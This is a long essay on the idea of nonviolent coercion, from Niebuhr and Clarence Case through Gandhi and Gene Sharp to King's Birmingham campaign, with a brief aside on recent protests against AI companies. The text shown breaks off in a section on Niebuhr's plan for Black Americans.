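# Nonviolent coercion from Niebuhr's Moral Man and Immoral Society to King's Letter from Birmingham Jail

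## Niebuhr, King and the question they shared

Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) was an American Protestant theologian, and Martin Luther King Jr. (1929–1968) was a Baptist minister who led campaigns against racial segregation in the American South. Both asked what a weaker group can do when a stronger one profits from an injustice and will not listen. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), Niebuhr answered that the weaker group has to apply pressure, and that a hopelessly outnumbered people does best with nonviolent coercion. This means forcing others to change what they do by withdrawing cooperation or obstructing them, without intending to destroy life or property. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) cited Niebuhr when explaining why Black citizens could not wait for white goodwill.

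The stronger party in that question is a privileged group, one that benefits from an existing arrangement and has the power to defend it. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, that was the white population, and more narrowly the officials and merchants who ran the city and its stores. Niebuhr called the weaker party the disinherited, meaning groups that lack a fair share of power, rights or wealth because others withhold it. He meant industrial workers as well as Black Americans.

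Activists now make the argument about the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they believe a few firms are profiting from a technology that endangers everyone else. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) covers a July march of hundreds of people to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers a nationwide protest in October that called for a freeze on AI development. Some advocates borrow directly from King. *Alistair’s Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his words on crisis and tension to argue for pickets, strikes and roadblocks to pause AI.

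### Niebuhr in Detroit and New York

Niebuhr grew up in Missouri and Illinois, the son of a German immigrant pastor, and studied at Yale, where he absorbed the optimism common in the liberal Protestantism of the time. In 1915, aged twenty-three, he became pastor of Bethel Evangelical Church in Detroit. Patterson, in *The Making of a Christian Realist*, traces most of his later thinking to the thirteen years he spent there. The congregation grew from eighteen families to nearly eight hundred members, including wage earners and wealthy people. Over the same years, Detroit became the center of the American car industry and its population grew from half a million to a million and a half. Niebuhr said those two facts about the city shaped him more than any books he had read.

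His particular opponent was Henry Ford, who justified his economic policies by humanitarian motives. The public story was that Ford's workers prospered under them, but on his pastoral rounds Niebuhr saw people who had become cogs in an assembly line that made great profits for Ford. One diary entry records a visit to a family in which the husband had lost his job and then fallen ill. The family belonged to no church and knew hardly anyone in the city.

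According to EBSCO's *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr found in Detroit that the industrialists were no less moral in their personal relations than the average worker. The trouble lay in a competitive system that ran on profit and on supply and demand, to which nobody could directly apply the simple teachings of Jesus. He had arrived expecting to bring about justice by nurturing love between people, but he left sympathetic to labor and thinking mainly about social structure and strategy.

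In 1928 he moved to Union Theological Seminary in New York, where he taught for the rest of his career. He also chaired the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organization, in 1931 and 1932. The King Institute's *Niebuhr, Reinhold* dates his break with the pacifist movement to 1933 and connects it with the book he had just published. Patterson relates the change to the rise of isolationism in the United States and fascism in Europe during the 1930s, and notes that Niebuhr later championed American intervention in the Second World War. The two accounts are compatible. Niebuhr recommended nonviolent pressure at about the time he was leaving pacifism, so his recommendation did not rest on a belief that force is always wrong.

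### Christian realism and the selfishness of groups

Niebuhr drew on these experiences to develop Christian realism, the view that self-interest runs through every person and institution, including the church, so Christians who want justice have to reckon with power as well as preach love. He grounded it in the doctrine of original sin, which, as Patterson puts it, he took seriously but not literally. He directed it against liberal Protestants, who expected benevolence to improve society, and Marxists, who located evil in property rather than in human beings.

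*Moral Man and Immoral Society* applies this outlook to politics. Its thesis, which the title nearly states, is that groups are more selfish than the people in them. Niebuhr thought the egoism of a class, a race or a nation was more persistent than the self-regard of a single person, though he did not think individuals were good. Someone may give up an advantage for a neighbor's sake, but a class will seldom do the same for another class, even if many of its members are generous at home.

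Race was one of Niebuhr's examples. In a sentence that the King Institute quotes, he wrote that the white race in America would not admit Black people to equal rights unless it was forced to, however many individual white people came to identify completely with the Black cause. He conceded to his opponents that any number of white individuals might be sympathetic, but denied that their sympathy would change how the group acted.

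This explains his distrust of moral suasion, the attempt to change people's conduct by appealing to their reason or conscience alone. Many liberal Protestants and educators put their hopes in it. Niebuhr thought it naive to rely chiefly on moral suasion and education, though he could still allow that sermons and schools do some good.

If appeals alone will not move a privileged group, others must put pressure on it, and for Niebuhr that pressure could be either a boycott or an armed revolt. In a passage that Baptist News Global reproduces, he called nonviolence "a particularly strategic instrument" for an oppressed group that is hopelessly in the minority, and he expected the emancipation of Black Americans to depend on such a strategy.

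### King before Birmingham

King grew up in Atlanta, where his father was pastor of Ebenezer Baptist Church. His grandfather and great-grandfather were also Baptist preachers, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. The church belonged to the tradition of the social gospel, a Protestant movement that treated social reform as part of the Christian message. By his own later account, King was "absolutely convinced of the natural goodness of man" until he came across Niebuhr's work as a student at Crozer Theological Seminary. He later wrote several papers on Niebuhr during his doctoral studies at Boston University. By 1963 he was president of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which had some eighty-five affiliates across the South.

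The two men admired each other. In 1965 King invited Niebuhr to join the Selma to Montgomery march for voting rights, and Niebuhr telegraphed back that only a severe stroke kept him from accepting. Two years later, as the King Institute recounts, Niebuhr defended King's right to speak against the Vietnam War and called him "one of the greatest religious leaders of our time."

King's Letter came thirty-one years after Niebuhr's book. Most of the dates for the last few months of that period come from BlackPast's *The Birmingham Campaign (1963)* and the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*.

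- 1932: Niebuhr publishes *Moral Man and Immoral Society*.
- 1933: He breaks with the pacifist movement.
- 1949: King encounters Niebuhr's thought at Crozer.
- 1958: King publishes *Stride Toward Freedom*, his account of the Montgomery bus boycott, and inscribes a copy to Niebuhr.
- January 16, 1963: Eleven Alabama clergymen urge opponents of desegregation to obey the courts.
- April 3, 1963: The Birmingham campaign opens with sit-ins, a march on city hall and a boycott of downtown merchants.
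- April 10, 1963: The city obtains a court order against the protests.
- April 12, 1963 (Good Friday): Police arrest King, and eight of the eleven clergymen issue a second statement.
- April 16, 1963: King and his colleagues settle on a final version of the Letter.
- May 19, 1963: The Letter first appears in the national press.
- June 12, 1963: *The Christian Century*, a Protestant weekly, prints it.

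### Birmingham and the eight clergymen

Birmingham's ordinances required segregation, and the men who enforced them had no intention of giving way. George Wallace had won the governorship of Alabama in 1962 on a promise to keep the races apart. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the city's commissioner of public safety, controlled the police and fire departments. Harvard Law School's *Rescuing MLK and his Children’s Crusade* recounts that he too vowed to defend white supremacy. King wrote that Birmingham was probably the most thoroughly segregated city in the country, and that it had more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than any other.

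On King's account, negotiation had already failed once. In September 1962 the city's merchants promised, among other things, to take down the humiliating racial signs in their stores. In return the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth, who led the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights, agreed to halt demonstrations. Months passed and the signs remained. Shuttlesworth's organization, an affiliate of King's, had asked King to stand ready to help. The organizers then waited until after Birmingham's mayoral election, in which Albert Boutwell, a milder segregationist, defeated Connor. When the court order came, they decided to disobey it. Police arrested King, Shuttlesworth and Ralph Abernathy, King's second-in-command, for parading without a permit.

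The clergymen issued their statement the same day. The signers, all white, were two Episcopal bishops, two Methodist bishops, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a Presbyterian moderator, the pastor of the First Baptist Church and a rabbi. The *Birmingham News* printed their text on page two the next morning. Bhamwiki's *A Call For Unity* preserves the headline, in which white clergymen urged "local Negroes" to withdraw from the demonstrations.

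In *Statement by Alabama Clergymen*, Carpenter, Durick, Grafman and colleagues (1963) called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and objected that outsiders were partly directing them. They did not name King. They argued that recent public events, probably the election, had opened the way to a constructive approach, and that local people, white and Black, knew the situation and could negotiate best. They also held that actions which incite hatred and violence, "however technically peaceful," had done nothing to resolve the city's problems. They praised the police and the local press for their calm, asked Black residents to stop supporting the protests, and said that people who are consistently denied their rights should go to the courts and local leaders, not into the streets.

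The record of the eight does not support seeing them as defenders of Wallace and Connor. In January, days after Wallace's inauguration, all of them had signed *The White Ministers’ Law and Order Statement* (Harmon, Grafman, Hardin and colleagues, 1963), an appeal directed mainly at white Alabamians who meant to resist desegregation. It said that defiance was neither right nor a solution, that court decisions could be challenged only by lawful means, and that every human being deserves respect as a creature made in the image of God. Three months later the eight gave Black protesters much the same advice, which was to use the courts and obey them in the meantime.

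The clergymen advised both audiences to obey the courts and wait, which let white segregationists keep segregation until a judge ended it while Black residents went on living under it. The clergymen did not discuss this difference, and in April they wrote of "racial friction and unrest" without mentioning segregation. One of King's first complaints was about this omission. He objected that they deplored the demonstrations but expressed no similar concern for the conditions that had caused them.

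### The reply from jail

King read the statement early in an eight-day imprisonment and began to draft an answer. He passed pieces to his lawyers, who carried them to the movement's headquarters, where the Reverend Wyatt Walker put them together. The result was a typed, twenty-one-page essay in the form of a personal letter to the eight clergymen. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, nobody ever sent it to them. The movement used it to answer critics across the country, many of whom shared the clergymen's view that elections were a better means of change than protest so soon after the voters had rejected Connor.

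Much of the Letter defends direct action, which includes sit-ins, marches, boycotts and similar acts that press a demand outside courts and elections. It can be lawful, as refusing to shop downtown usually is, or it can break the law, as the Good Friday march did. King placed direct action last among four steps in any nonviolent campaign. Organizers first collect the facts to establish whether an injustice exists, and then they try to negotiate. The third step is what he called self-purification, which in Birmingham meant workshops where volunteers asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back and endure jail. King agreed with the clergymen that negotiation was the better path, and said that direct action served it by creating a crisis that would force a community that had refused to negotiate to face the issue.

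King cited Niebuhr in the Letter when he answered critics who had asked why the protesters did not give the new city administration time to act. He replied that Boutwell was much gentler than Connor but still a segregationist, and that without pressure from civil rights supporters he would not see how futile it was to resist desegregation. The movement, King wrote, had not made a single gain without determined legal and nonviolent pressure, and history showed that "privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily." Individuals might see the moral light and give up an unjust position on their own, but, as Niebuhr had reminded people, "groups tend to be more immoral than individuals." The personal decency of a mayor, or of eight clergymen, was therefore no reason to expect white Birmingham to act without pressure.

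## What Niebuhr meant by nonviolent coercion

If white Birmingham would not act without pressure, the kind of pressure matters. In the ninth chapter of *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, Niebuhr asked how people can keep their moral values in a political struggle. "Non-violence," he wrote, "is essentially non-cooperation." He meant refusing to take part in the ordinary processes of society. People can refuse to pay taxes, which he classed as civil disobedience, refuse to trade with the group they want to influence (a boycott), or refuse to do their customary work (a strike).

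Niebuhr thought noncooperation could do harm even though it consists of not doing something. It prevents its targets from doing what they want to do. A strike destroys property values when it brings a factory to a halt, and it can endanger a whole community if the strikers provide a vital service. A boycott can take away a town's livelihood, and he thought it would certainly kill people if it went on long enough. He expected such effects to be more certain in a complex, interdependent society, where more people rely on each service.

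Many pacifists of the time recommended nonviolence as a way to avoid coercing anyone. Niebuhr recommended it too, for reasons to do with the position of an oppressed minority, but he wanted its supporters to admit that it was coercion.

### Case and the origin of the term

Niebuhr drew on the sociologist Clarence Marsh Case, whose book *Non-Violent Coercion* (1923) grew out of a doctoral dissertation on passive resistance. Case began with religious sects that refused to fight, such as the Mennonites and the Quakers, and went on to strikes, boycotts and Gandhi's campaigns in South Africa and India. He admitted that his title looked odd, like a lion and a lamb yoked together. He had set out to study nonviolence and coercion separately, but came to think that neither worked properly alone. *Review of a classical book* (2015), in the *Journal of Resistance Studies*, lists Case's work among the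 few significant early studies of Gandhi's nonviolent practice.

According to Case, people can resist others or change their conduct in only three ways: persuasion, nonviolent coercion and violence. Persuasion convinces the other person, by argument or by suffering, that a course of action is right or expedient. Suffering can persuade when a persecutor watches a victim endure blows without hitting back and is overcome by remorse or admiration. Both forms of persuasion change the other person's attitude.

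Coercion does not change the attitude of the person coerced. Case gives the example of an employer whose workers strike to stop him from buying raw materials from non-union sources. The employer can change suppliers or let production stop. He wants neither, and nobody has threatened him with physical force or convinced him that either option is good. Whichever he chooses, he is "non-violently coerced it is true, but coerced nevertheless."

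This works because the employer depends on the strikers. Case thought that every social arrangement, even the worst tyranny, needs some voluntary cooperation from the people it exploits, and that strikers and boycotters take advantage of this need. They apply pressure by withholding something they control, such as their labor or their business as shoppers.

Case was more cautious than his title suggests about what the method could achieve. He called it a two-edged sword, since strikers lose wages while the employer loses output, and he approved of this because it kept any group from using the weapon irresponsibly. But he expected most campaigns to fade into apathy or turn violent, and believed the risk grew the longer a struggle lasted. He thought people who could vote would do better to win control of the state, and that nonviolent coercion was useful until they did. That advice offered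 little to most Black people in Alabama in 1963, because officials kept them from registering to vote.

### Nonresistance and persuasion

Niebuhr's definition excludes nonresistance, or yielding to a wrong without opposing it. Nonresistance is a religious ideal that Christians usually base on the Sermon on the Mount's instruction to turn the other cheek, and it isn't presented as politically effective. If a neighbor seizes a nonresistant's field, the nonresistant lets him have it. If he organizes the village to refuse the neighbor's grain, he is resisting, however gently he behaves. Case found the word "nonresistance" so self-contradictory that he kept it for extremely submissive conduct.

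The two are easy to mix up because pacifists have often endorsed both. In *Introduction to Non-violence*, written during the Second World War, Paullin tried to clear up the resulting confusion in the pacifist movement by arranging methods on a scale from violence with hatred to complete reliance on love and goodwill. Nonviolent coercion comes near the middle, next to the nonviolence of people who simply have no weapons. Gandhi's method is a step closer to goodwill, and nonresistance is a step beyond that. Paullin noted that of the ten or so names for the pacifist position, only "non-resistance" implies giving in to the wrongdoer.

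Niebuhr also distinguished nonviolent coercion from persuasion. Gandhi often called his method "soul-force" or "truth-force." Niebuhr argued that, taken strictly, these terms mean an appeal to an opponent's reason and goodwill, which is a form of education. The appeal may be very dramatic. For example, lawmakers may repeal an unjust law out of sympathy when they see protesters suffer in jail for breaking it. This is still education as long as the protesters place no external restraint on the lawmakers.

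So nonviolent action is coercive if its target can't ignore it and carry on as before. A governor can ignore a petition, or a row of prisoners singing hymns, and go on governing, but a general refusal to pay taxes empties his treasury whether or not it moves him.

A single campaign usually does both at once, which makes the test harder to apply than it sounds. A tax refuser who goes to jail deprives the government of revenue and also shows it his suffering. Niebuhr's distinction is therefore better for classifying the effects of an action than the action itself. If the government gives in, an observer still has to find out whether it gave in because of the lost revenue or the sight of the prisoners, and the officials themselves may not know.

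### How nonviolence differs from violence

Niebuhr had the most trouble distinguishing nonviolent coercion from violence, because he had already conceded that boycotts and strikes can ruin people and even kill them. He also did not think noncooperation spares the innocent. His example was Lancashire, in the north of England, whose mills had long sold much of their cotton cloth to India. Gandhi asked Indians to refuse foreign cloth and spin their own. Niebuhr wrote that the boycott impoverished Lancashire's cotton spinners, though they could hardly be held responsible for British imperialism.

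Niebuhr probably blamed Gandhi's boycott too much for the spinners' losses, since Japanese manufacturers and India's own mills had been taking the same market for years. Still, the boycott added to those losses, and the spinners had no power to grant what Gandhi wanted. Niebuhr also expected that if the League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Japan, which had invaded Manchuria in 1931, the workers with the least influence on Japanese policy would suffer the most. The League never imposed them. He thought any method of coercion would have this effect, because no one can put pressure on a community without hurting members who depend on its policies but did not make them.

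Because the amount and direction of the harm do not distinguish violent from nonviolent coercion, Niebuhr located the difference in intent. Someone who bombs a mill means to destroy it, while someone who boycotts its cloth may cause it to close without that being the purpose. Niebuhr added that violence is aggressive and noncooperation is negative. He thought this difference mattered more than the degree of destruction, though he agreed that violence usually destroys far more.

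The appeal to intent needs qualification. A boycott works by costing the merchant money, so the boycotters do intend the loss. They need not intend his ruin, and they would be glad to see him recover as soon as he gives in. A bomber may also hope for an early surrender, but he has to destroy something to apply any pressure. Intent also becomes a weaker excuse as a campaign goes on. Organizers who keep up a blockade of food after children have begun to starve can truthfully say they don't want anyone to die, but few people would accept this as an answer.

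Niebuhr also distinguishes withholding something that was one's own to give, as a boycotter does, from taking something that belonged to somebody else, as an arsonist does. This is close to Case's point that strikers and shoppers withhold only what they control. The distinction explains why a long consumer boycott still looks different from a fire, even if the store's losses are the same.

Earlier in the book, Niebuhr had written that once people accept coercion in politics, "we can make no absolute distinctions between nonviolent and violent types of coercion." An article in the conservative journal Modern Age quotes this sentence as evidence that he had turned the ethics of means and ends into a technical problem, a "radically utilitarian recipe" for doing harm to achieve historical ends. Niebuhr did refuse to rule out violence entirely, but he held that the differences between the two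 methods were important, and most of the chapter on moral values explains why they usually favor nonviolence. Case drew a firmer line and considered private violence evil in itself, whatever its object.

Case's position, however, depended on his definition of violence, which Paullin quotes as the "unlawful or unregulated use of destructive physical force against persons or things." Paullin objected that a war authorized by a government would then not be violent. He instead defined violence as any willful use of force that injures people physically or psychologically. That definition covers war, but because it includes psychological injury, it also covers some boycotts. Niebuhr's emphasis on intended destruction avoids both results, since it makes a lawful war violent but not a boycott that frightens a shopkeeper.

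Motive is separate from the intent to destroy, and Niebuhr illustrated this too, with Case's account of the Doukhobors, a Christian pacifist sect from Russia, thousands of whom had settled in Canada around 1900. In the episode Niebuhr cited, they used pacifist methods out of spite, so nonviolence does not prove goodwill. Case had written more generally that nonviolent coercion, more than persuasion or violence, is good or bad according to its object and the spirit of the people who use it.

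The spiteful Doukhobors were still nonviolent on Niebuhr's definition, because it concerns what people do and what they intend to destroy, not whether they love their opponents or whether their cause is just. In the 1950s the White Citizens' Councils, which organized resistance to desegregation across the South, had Black activists fired and cut off their credit. This was also coercive noncooperation. Calling a boycott nonviolent therefore doesn't justify it, and anyone defending one has to justify its aim and the harm to its likely victims separately.

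### The dispute over Gandhi

In the early 1930s Mohandas Gandhi was the world's best-known practitioner of nonviolence, and Niebuhr admired him but charged him with confusing nonresistance and nonviolent resistance. Gandhi called his method soul-force and contrasted it with the "body-force" of people who fight. He named Jesus and Socrates as its purest examples while he was leading boycotts and strikes. Niebuhr replied that resistance does not become spiritual merely because it is negative, and that it is physical coercion if it places physical restraints on what other people can do. He called Gandhi's mistake a "pardonable confusion" in someone trying to combine the insights of a saint with the demands of statecraft.

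Niebuhr added that Gandhi confused the moral meaning of the two methods and never adopted nonresistance. Gandhi had supported the British government in the First World War on the ground that he lived under its protection. In 1921 he let his followers burn foreign cloth, which distressed his friend C. F. Andrews, an English missionary. Niebuhr concluded from episodes like these that Gandhi was a realist in his politics, but that his description of his own methods did not fully reflect this realism.

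Gandhi's words during the noncooperation campaign of 1920–22 support much of this. Case reports that Gandhi openly wanted to paralyze the government of India to wring justice from it. In September 1921 Gandhi called noncooperation "a religious and strictly moral movement" and wrote in the same sentence that it "deliberately aims at the overthrow of the Government." When the Duke of Connaught visited Madras, the authorities built platforms for 30,000 people and, according to a newspaper account that Case quotes, thirty came. The low attendance may have embarrassed the Duke more than it coerced him, but the mass refusal of taxes that Gandhi planned as the campaign's final stage would have been coercive by any definition.

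One answer from Gandhi's defenders is that his method does not coerce. Paullin records the view of Gandhi and many of his followers that satyagraha, Gandhi's name for the method, only marshals sympathy and public opinion and so works by persuasion. But Krishnalal Shridharani, whose *War Without Violence* (1939) served American pacifists as a textbook on Gandhi's methods, granted that satyagraha contained an element of coercion, "if in a somewhat modified form." He proposed calling it "compulsion" because many people associated coercion with revenge. Since a sympathetic expert objected only to the word, Niebuhr seems to have been right that satyagraha coerces.

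A better reply begins with Gandhi's own distinctions. He gave up the phrase "passive resistance" in South Africa because Europeans understood it as a weapon of the weak that could involve hatred and end in violence. Since he wanted a different word for what he meant, he almost certainly knew that people may refuse to cooperate for bad reasons. Joan Bondurant, an American political scientist who wrote a classic study of Gandhi, built on this. Chabot explains in *Book Review* that she contrasted satyagraha with duragraha, a stubborn form of resistance whose users assume from the start that they are righteous and their opponents wrong. The spiteful Doukhobors would be a clear case of duragraha. People who practice satyagraha, on this view, may apply pressure but remain willing to learn that they are mistaken.

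Bondurant's contrast answers the suggestion that Gandhi had merely given a boycott a spiritual name. But the difference is in the resisters' attitude, which doesn't change how a boycott affects a mill worker in Lancashire. Niebuhr could accept the contrast and still hold that both kinds of resistance coerce.

The political theorist Karuna Mantena goes further and disputes the picture of Gandhi as a saint with political duties. In *Another Realism*, Mantena (2012) argues that Gandhi based his nonviolence on a realist analysis of politics that treated conflict, domination and violence as permanent tendencies. He judged actions by their consequences in a particular setting and by their psychological effect on the people involved. On this reading, Gandhi began from much the same premises as Niebuhr and had thought hard about how pressure provokes fear and resentment. In a later chapter, *Competing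 Theories of Nonviolent Politics*, Mantena (2023) rejects the common division between "principled" nonviolence, which scholars usually ascribe to Gandhi and King, and "strategic" nonviolence. She argues that both men tied practices such as self-discipline and suffering to political strategy.

Some of Gandhi's decisions are easier to understand this way. In April 1919, after riots broke out, he suspended civil disobedience, saying that he had underrated the forces of evil. In early 1922 he abandoned mass civil disobedience just before it was due to begin because, he told an American reporter, the country was not ready. A leader interested only in coercion would have been reluctant to give up his strongest means of pressure, and one interested only in moral purity would have had little reason to plan the campaign. Gandhi appears to have believed that undisciplined pressure would fail politically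 as well as morally, and Mantena's account makes sense of both parts of that belief.

Mantena's reading is closer to Niebuhr's than it first appears, since Niebuhr also called Gandhi a realist. They differ over whether the language of soul-force was a mistake. Niebuhr thought it hid the coercion. If Mantena is right, it referred to a discipline that made the coercion work and limited the damage. A person can accept her point about discipline and still agree with Niebuhr that a boycott restrains its targets however disciplined the boycotters are. King had his own objection to Niebuhr's account of pacifism, though he agreed with much else in the book.

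### Gene Sharp's narrower meaning

Later researchers dropped most of the religious language. The most influential was Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who spent about fifteen years on *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Martin (2013), in *The Politics of Gene Sharp*, observes that Sharp built on Gandhi's work but departed from it by justifying nonviolent action on pragmatic grounds. Like Case, Sharp held that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. He argued that rulers need obedience, labor, skills and money, and lose power when people withhold these.

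In *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, an abridgment of that work, Sharp (2013) distinguishes the ways a campaign can succeed. In conversion, the rarest outcome, opponents come to share the protesters' view. In accommodation, they do not change their minds about the issue but grant the demand, perhaps to limit their losses or get rid of a nuisance, although they could still have held out. In nonviolent coercion, they want to go on resisting but can't, because the defiance is too widespread to repress, the system has stopped working, or the police and soldiers won't carry out orders. Sharp later added disintegration, in which the regime falls apart so completely that nobody is left to surrender.

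Sharp's meaning of "nonviolent coercion" is much narrower than the older one. In Case's example, the employer could let his factory stand idle but chooses to change suppliers instead, so Sharp would call this accommodation. Case would call it coercion, because the strikers have constrained the employer to act against his will. Niebuhr wrote of restraining people and preventing them from doing what they wish. His usage covers both accommodation and coercion in Sharp's sense, without distinguishing them.

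The difference affects what counts as evidence. If a store takes down its segregation signs during a boycott, Niebuhr's claim requires only that the owner would not have done so without the pressure. Sharp's definition requires that the owner had no workable way to keep them up. Few boycotts can meet that standard, but a campaign that falls well short of it may still have forced a change in Niebuhr's sense.

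Sharp's categories also clarify the role of dependence. He lists conditions that make coercion more likely, including very large numbers of resisters, an opponent who relies on them, and the ability to keep going for a significant time. If the resisters supply nothing the opponent needs, their refusal to cooperate is only symbolic, though they may still influence the opponent indirectly by persuading others who do supply something.

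### Hunger strikes and blocked doorways

Niebuhr's definition fits taxes, trade and labor well, but it is harder to apply to a hunger strike or a crowd sitting in front of an entrance.

A company or government does not depend on a hunger striker's eating and can keep operating while she starves. In that respect her fast places no external restraint on anyone, so under Niebuhr's definition it is persuasion, a very dramatic form of education. Case agreed that it was persuasion through suffering, but he noticed that the faster inflicts the suffering on purpose, to confront someone with a dilemma that consenting would end. He concluded that the fast "partakes of the nature of non-violent coercion."

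Which description fits depends on what the target would lose if the faster died. In September 1932, Gandhi began a fast in prison against a British plan to give separate electorates to the Dalits, the castes that Hindus treated as untouchable. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who had argued for the plan, gave it up within days in return for reserved seats. He feared reprisals against Dalits if Gandhi died, and he later described the fast as coercion. Gandhi had not persuaded him, and the threat he faced came from other people's anger. On Niebuhr's test, that looks much more like coercion than education. If a fast threatens nothing except a painful conscience, the word "coercion" is harder to justify, although Paullin's broad definition might even count the fast as violence if it caused lasting psychological injury.

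The blocked doorway raises the opposite problem. It is obviously coercive, because people who want to enter the building can't, but it may not be noncooperation. Unlike a striking worker, who withholds her own labor, the protesters take away other people's access. This falls outside Case's account, since the protesters never controlled the passage, and it fits badly with Niebuhr's description of nonviolence as negative.

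The obstruction still counts as nonviolent by intent, though, because the protesters mean to keep people out, not to destroy life or property. If they chain the doors of a hospital, they may endanger lives, and the argument about the starving city applies to them too. But protesters who step aside for an ambulance and go limp when the police lift them are much less violent than rioters. Niebuhr's two marks of violence, destructive intent and aggressive character, therefore conflict here, since the obstruction is more aggressive than a boycott but lacks the intent that he thought people were right to treat as the mark of violence.

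Sharp divided his 198 methods into protest and persuasion, noncooperation, and a third category for such cases, nonviolent intervention, in which people disrupt a situation directly. The lunch-counter sit-ins in Birmingham belong in this third category, along with the blocked doorway. Black customers who sat down and asked for coffee were offering the store their business, and the store refused it. They applied pressure by occupying seats that the owner wanted for white customers. A definition of nonviolent coercion has to include obstruction as well as withdrawal, or it leaves out some of the best-known protests of the civil rights movement.

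## Why Niebuhr recommended it to the disinherited

Since a boycott can serve good or bad ends, Niebuhr needed a separate argument for why oppressed people should use one. He spread it over the last chapters of *Moral Man and Immoral Society* and never set it out as a list, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Every social peace already contains coercion, most of it hidden.
2. Equal justice is a higher goal than peace.
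3. People should therefore judge coercion first by its purpose, and only then by its method.
4. Among the methods that could serve a just purpose, the best is the one that does least harm to reason and goodwill. This is usually a nonviolent one.
5. A group that is hopelessly outnumbered cannot win by force of arms.

Niebuhr concluded that nonviolent coercion suited Black Americans particularly well. By then, he also considered it settled that privileged groups seldom yield to appeals alone.

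### Coercion in times of peace

Niebuhr complained that moralists notice coercion only when somebody disturbs the peace. A dominant group can use economic power, propaganda and the ordinary processes of government, so it rarely needs violence. If a Black sharecropper in Mississippi tried to register to vote in 1932, the registrar could fail him on a literacy test and his landlord could evict him, all quietly and within the law.

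Some of the coercion was open. The theologian James Cone writes in *The Cross and the Lynching Tree* (2011) that white Christians lynched nearly five thousand Black men and women between 1880 and 1940 to terrorize the rest of the Black community. An observer who condemned only the protesters for using force would have ignored most of the force being used.

Niebuhr ranked equal justice above peace. He compared any existing peace to an armistice, which leaves each side with the power it held when the fighting stopped. A pacifist could agree that segregation was coercive and still object that more coercion would only make matters worse. Niebuhr answered that holding back leaves the older coercion in place, so people who do nothing still share responsibility for it. His answer is convincing where the injustice is severe and lasting, as it was in Mississippi, but less so where the injustice is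 slight and the struggle could do great damage. Niebuhr allowed for this by asking people to keep coercion to a minimum.

### Which purposes justify coercion

Niebuhr judged a purpose by whether it served greater equality. He put a war to free a nation, a race or a class in a different moral category from the use of force to preserve an empire or a ruling class. He wrote, as quoted in the historical article *Reinhold Niebuhr* (2000), that Indians under British rule, Black Americans and industrial workers had "a higher moral right to challenge their oppressors" than the oppressors had to keep power by force. By this test, Black shoppers were right to use economic pressure to end segregation, while the White Citizens' Councils were wrong to use it to preserve segregation.

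But any group can claim to be fighting for justice. In December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted in principle Germany's demand for equal rights in armaments. Hitler came to power the next month, and his government kept talking about equality while it rearmed. White southerners often described themselves as a minority that Washington was bullying.

Niebuhr saw this difficulty and admitted that no impartial tribunal exists to hear such claims. His own theory made the difficulty worse, because he believed that groups deceive themselves about their interests. Gushee (2014), in *Reinhold Niebuhr, Eric Garner and white privilege*, highlights his example of privileged groups that deny the oppressed any chance to develop their abilities and then accuse them of lacking those abilities, as white people did when they called Black citizens unfit to vote. People who reason like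 this may be entirely sincere, so their sincerity is poor evidence that their cause is just.

The test is still of some use without a tribunal. Anyone could find out who was allowed to vote in Alabama, or how much the state spent per white pupil and per Black pupil, and those facts more or less settled the case of Black southerners. Such facts would settle much less in a quarrel between two groups that both hold power, or in one that isn't about unequal shares. A just purpose also doesn't determine how much harm people may do in pursuing it, so Niebuhr had to compare methods as well.

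### What he thought nonviolence would gain

People who get hurt in a conflict tend to hate whoever hurt them, and the hatred outlasts the conflict. Nonviolent resisters hurt their opponents too, but Niebuhr pointed out that they accept more suffering than they inflict, and their opponents can see this. He thought this reduced resentment on both sides, so the parties could keep reasoning and bargaining during the struggle. Nonviolent resistance takes discipline, and he looked to religion to help people maintain it, since those who recognize their own failings in an enemy find him harder to hate.

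The same discipline helps resisters distinguish a system from the people in it. Niebuhr thought individuals were seldom as bad as the arrangements they served, so a personal attack strikes them as unfair and hardens them. Gandhi took care to separate individual Englishmen from British imperialism. By contrast, Niebuhr believed the abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison had united the South behind slavery by verbally abusing slaveholders.

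Garrison is an awkward example. He was a nonresistant who rejected even defensive war, so it was his language that angered the slaveholders. A nonviolent campaign can evidently still cause plenty of resentment. Slaveholders also had enormous sums invested in slavery, and on Niebuhr's own view of privileged groups, they would have defended it against a politer critic too.

Niebuhr thought the most important effect of nonviolence was on the neutral community, his term for onlookers to a conflict whose approval both sides need. A privileged group normally starts with an advantage among them because it identifies its interests "with the peace and order of society," a phrase Gushee quotes. Its challengers then look like criminals, and the onlookers side with the police. Challengers who do not fight are harder to see as criminals. Niebuhr observed that British calls for law and order in India were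 no longer quite as convincing as before.

Niebuhr warned that even a nonviolent campaign would be accused of treason and violence if it really threatened existing arrangements. He claimed only that the accusations would confuse onlookers less easily. The eight Birmingham clergymen made an accusation of this sort in 1963.

Niebuhr gives conscience a larger role in this part of the argument than he usually does. If groups are as selfish as he says, it isn't obvious why onlookers should care about an injustice to somebody else. The most likely explanation is that they have less to lose. A shopkeeper in Chicago gave up nothing when a lunch counter in Alabama began to serve Black customers, so he had little selfish reason to ignore his conscience.

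If that is right, the advantage exists only where some onlookers have power over the outcome and little stake in it. Most white Alabamians had a stake, so protesters there had to reach people in the North and officials in Washington. Niebuhr could not have had evidence of how those audiences reacted in the 1960s.

### The plan for Black Americans

Niebuhr applied this to Black Americans in a few pages. He first explained why white goodwill would not be enough. He credited white philanthropists with founding schools that educated many Black leaders, but the schools helped individuals advance within segregation and did not attack it directly.

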